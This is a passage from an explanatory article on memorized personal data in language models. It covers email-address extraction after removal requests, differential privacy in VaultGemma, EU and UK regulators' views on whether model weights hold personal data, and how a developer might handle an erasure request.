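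The second experiment imitated removal requests. The researchers deleted every address they had extracted with greedy decoding and fine-tuned the original model again on the remaining data. The new model revealed addresses that the previous one had not. They needed four rounds before the same prompts produced no more addresses. Deleting a random tenth of the addresses also exposed new ones. To rule out chance differences between training runs, they trained five more models on the unchanged data. These revealed fewer distinct addresses than the models trained after a removal.

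The newly exposed addresses were already among the more probable ones in the first model, so they were probably close to being extractable from the start. The researchers also found 177 addresses that became extractable only when the model later trained on text with similar names. When they removed the overlapping text and repeated that stretch of training, only 10 of the addresses could still be extracted.

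Guessing may explain part of these results. A model that trains on more addresses gets better at composing them from names, and Luo and colleagues found that most of the email addresses that models completed correctly were easy to guess. Even so, a developer who removes only the data of people who complain may expose others, and has to test the new model for everyone's data. Scrubbing all addresses works better against this problem, since training on fewer addresses generally meant that fewer could be extracted.

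### Limiting the influence of each record

Differential privacy is a mathematical limit on how much one record can affect the outcome of training. A training method M satisfies it if, for any two datasets x and x′ that differ in one record, and any set S of possible models,

P[M(x) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × P[M(x′) ∈ S] + δ

The formula uses probabilities because training involves random choices. Epsilon (ε) limits the leakage, so a smaller value gives stronger protection. Delta (δ) is a very small allowance for failure. S can be the set of models that give the right answer to a particular question. If ε is 2, the probability that training produces such a model with the record is at most e², or about 7.4, times the probability without it, plus δ.

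To limit how much any one record affects the model, the developer caps the length of each record's gradient, adds up the gradients in a batch, and adds random noise to the sum. The result still reflects patterns that thousands of records share, but the noise mostly hides a detail found in only one.

A differential privacy guarantee protects individual records, and a record can be a sequence of tokens, a document or everything from one person. In *VaultGemma*, Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues (2025) chose sequences of 1,024 tokens for Google's 1-billion-parameter model, with ε of at most 2 and δ of at most 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰. A long document may span several sequences. Their sampling could also include the same document up to seven times, and the guarantee counts each copy as a separate record.

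If a fact appears in k protected sequences, removing each one can change the probability that the model guesses the fact by a factor of up to e^ε, or e^(kε) in total. The table applies this to two cases. In the first, a model that never saw a person's ten-digit phone number guesses it once in 10 billion tries. In the second, a model that never saw Velhartová's page is assumed to guess "Brno" from her surname 10 percent of the time. The limits in the table include δ, which also grows with k.

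| Sequences with the fact | Largest increase in probability | Limit for the phone number | Limit for "Brno" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.4 times | Less than 1 in a billion | 74% |
| 2 | 55 times | 6 in a billion | No useful limit |
| 7 | 1.2 million times | 1 in 7,000 | No useful limit |
| 12 | 26 billion times | No useful limit | No useful limit |

The guarantee is strong for a phone number that appears once or twice, and weak for a fact that is easy to guess or appears on many pages. It limits the worst-case risk, and the real risk may be far lower.

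A guarantee that covers all of a person's records would avoid the problem of repetition, but the developer needs to know which records belong to whom. This is feasible for some private collections. For example, *Differentially Private Mixing of Public Datasets Improves Private Learning* (2026) describes fine-tuning a 355-million-parameter model on Enron emails with a guarantee for each user. Web pages aren't labeled by person, and other people write much of the information about a person that appears on them.

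### What VaultGemma gives up

Sinha and colleagues ran the usual 50-token completion test on about a million passages from VaultGemma's training data. They detected no memorization, even when they also counted continuations that differed from the original in up to 10 percent of the text.

However, ordinary Gemma models, trained without differential privacy, also do well on this kind of test. *Gemma 2* (2024) reports memorization rates below 0.1 percent, and *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025) reports that no personal information was found in the text its models had memorized. Since such tests also miss reworded facts, the formal guarantee is better evidence of VaultGemma's privacy than its test result of zero.

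The protection came with a large loss of ability. Sinha and colleagues compared VaultGemma with Gemma 3 1B and with a version of GPT-2 from 2019:

| Test | VaultGemma 1B | Gemma 3 1B | GPT-2 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia questions (TriviaQA) | 11.2% | 39.8% | 6.0% |
| Easy science questions (ARC-E) | 51.8% | 71.3% | 51.1% |
| Choosing how a passage continues (HellaSwag) | 39.1% | 61.0% | 47.9% |

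Some of the gap between VaultGemma and Gemma 3 may come from Gemma 3's newer training methods, since VaultGemma used Gemma 2's data and methods. Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026) added a comparison with Gemma 2 2B in *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*. Gemma 2 2B was trained on the same data mixture as VaultGemma but is twice as large. They had each model write encyclopedia articles and used another language model to check the claims. On science topics, 39.5 percent of VaultGemma's claims were correct, compared with 50.3 percent for Gemma 2 2B and 50.4 percent for Gemma 3 1B. GPT-2 XL scored 39.1 percent, although it was trained before Wikipedia had articles on these topics.

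The noise that hides a rare private fact also hides a rare public one. Ramesh and colleagues trained GPT-2 for 15 passes on invented facts, such as the capitals of fictional places. Without noise, the pretrained model learned facts that appeared once per pass. With ε at 13 or below, it learned none, not even those that appeared 60 times per pass, or 900 times in all. For repeated facts, actual protection can therefore be much stronger than the worst-case limit implies. The experiment was small, though, and the same amount of noise does less damage in larger batches, such as VaultGemma's of about 518,000 sequences. When the models had failed to learn a fact, they tended to write something false rather than leave it out.

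Outsiders can partly check a privacy guarantee after release. Rossi and colleagues find random strings in the training data, such as wallet addresses, and generate new strings of the same kind. They then measure how often the model ranks the real string near the top. If that happens more often than ε allows, the guarantee must be wrong. This check requires access to some of the training data. The guarantee covers only pretraining, not details that a user adds through ordinary fine-tuning.

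### Do weights contain personal data?

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people a right to have their personal data erased. The usual deadline is one month, which can be extended to three in difficult cases. Search engines routinely handle such requests, and Google receives about 47,000 a month, according to Staufer. The same right applies to a model's weights only if the weights contain personal data.

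The data protection authority of the German state of Hamburg concluded in its discussion paper *Large Language Models and Personal Data* (2024) that language models do not contain personal data. It reasoned that a trained model "lacks the necessary direct, targeted association to individuals", as quoted in Bloomberg Tax's *Personal Info in AI Models Threatens Split in US, EU Approach* (2024). On this view, merely storing a model is not processing personal data. Digital Policy Alert's *Published HmbBfDI position on nexus between the General Data Protection Regulation* explains that people can still ask the provider or operator of a chatbot to correct or delete personal data in its inputs and outputs. Denmark's authority also holds that language models contain no personal data. The law firm MoFo (2024) notes that, under this position, nobody can direct an erasure request at the model itself,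 and unlawful training does not make later use of the model unlawful.

The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national authorities, took a different position in December 2024. It issued Opinion 28/2024 after the Irish authority asked when a model counts as anonymous (EDPB, 2024). According to a summary by the law firm Slaughter and May, models trained on personal data are not always anonymous, so authorities have to examine each one. A model qualifies only if it is very unlikely that anyone could identify people from it or extract their data with queries. The opinion does not bind national authorities directly, but they must take the utmost account of it, and a dispute can lead to a binding decision, according to slides from the EDPB (2025).

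*Machine Learners Should Acknowledge the Legal Implications of Large Language Models* (2025) supports the view that a model could itself be personal data if it has memorized such data. According to the paper, personal data also remain legally protected after someone makes them public. The experimental evidence is mixed. Small models can link some people to their birthplaces or email addresses, so it is hard to claim that weights in general hold no such links. But many right answers are guesses, and the rates of right answers differ so much between models that a single answer on whether models are personal data would be arbitrary.

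The board published two relevant drafts in July 2026. One of them, *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026), was open for consultation until 30 October. *It's all 'relative'* (Chatzitheodorou, 2026) describes this draft's approach as specific to the recipient, so the same data can be anonymous for one organization and personal for another, depending on the means each is reasonably likely to use to identify people. If authorities apply this approach to published weights, a developer could find it hard to argue that its model is anonymous for everyone, because some recipients can fine-tune it and read its internal activations.

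The other draft, *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* (2026), concentrates on the stages before release. It recommends excluding some kinds of data and websites, filtering by pattern, deleting or anonymizing personal data early, and limiting memorization. For sensitive data that a developer collects by accident, such as health details, the board sees a possible parallel in *GC and Others*, an EU court ruling that tied a search engine's duties to its responsibilities, powers and capabilities. The parallel would apply only if the developer takes measures to prevent the collection and spread of such data.

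Britain's Information Commission set out its expectations for developers on 8 October 2026, including how to handle people's rights over their data. In *Mind the gap*, Jameson finds these expectations broadly in line with the EU's guidance, with differences on documentation and sensitive data.

### Following an erasure request

Suppose Velhartová asks a developer to erase her birthplace. The developer can first find and delete her page in its stored training data. The dispute about weights does not affect this step, because the training data are ordinary text files. The developer should then test whether the model has stored the fact, allowing for the effects of wording and language and for lucky guesses.

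If the model seems to have stored the fact, the developer can block it in its own chat service within days, but this does not affect downloaded copies of the model. Unlearning is faster than retraining but may only suppress the fact rather than remove it. Leaving pages about the person out of the next pretraining run is more reliable, though that model may be many months away.

The developer can then publish the corrected weights, remove the old ones from its download page, and urge users to switch. Article 17 of the GDPR requires an organization that must erase personal data it has made public to take reasonable steps to inform others who process them. Publishing weights would probably not trigger this duty under Hamburg's view that the weights hold no personal data, but it might under the board's view.

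A correction can also draw attention to what it removes. Someone who has the model from before and after the correction can compare their answers, and Borkar and colleagues cite earlier work in which unlearning made it easier to tell which data a model had trained on. A warning should therefore avoid naming Velhartová or describing the deleted fact. Combining many requests in one update would also make each one harder to identify.

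Velhartová can also send her request separately to companies that run the old model for their own customers, but she would first have to find out who they are. Simmons & Simmons' *Do LLMs actually store data?* describes a strict reading of the law under which such companies must check, before using a model, whether personal data can be extracted from it and, if so, whether its training complied with the GDPR. This could give them a reason to switch to the corrected version.

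Nobody can recall the existing copies or compile a complete list of them, and anyone who has the old file can keep running it offline on a laptop indefinitely. Other developers may also have fine-tuned the old weights, compressed them or merged them into new models under different names. Correcting the original doesn't change any of these versions.

A fact that appears on one obscure page is usually much easier to get from that page than from a small model, which may not reproduce it. Velhartová can ask the website to delete the page and search engines to stop showing it in searches for her name. Deletion would also keep the page out of future web collections, but would not remove it from those that developers have already stored.
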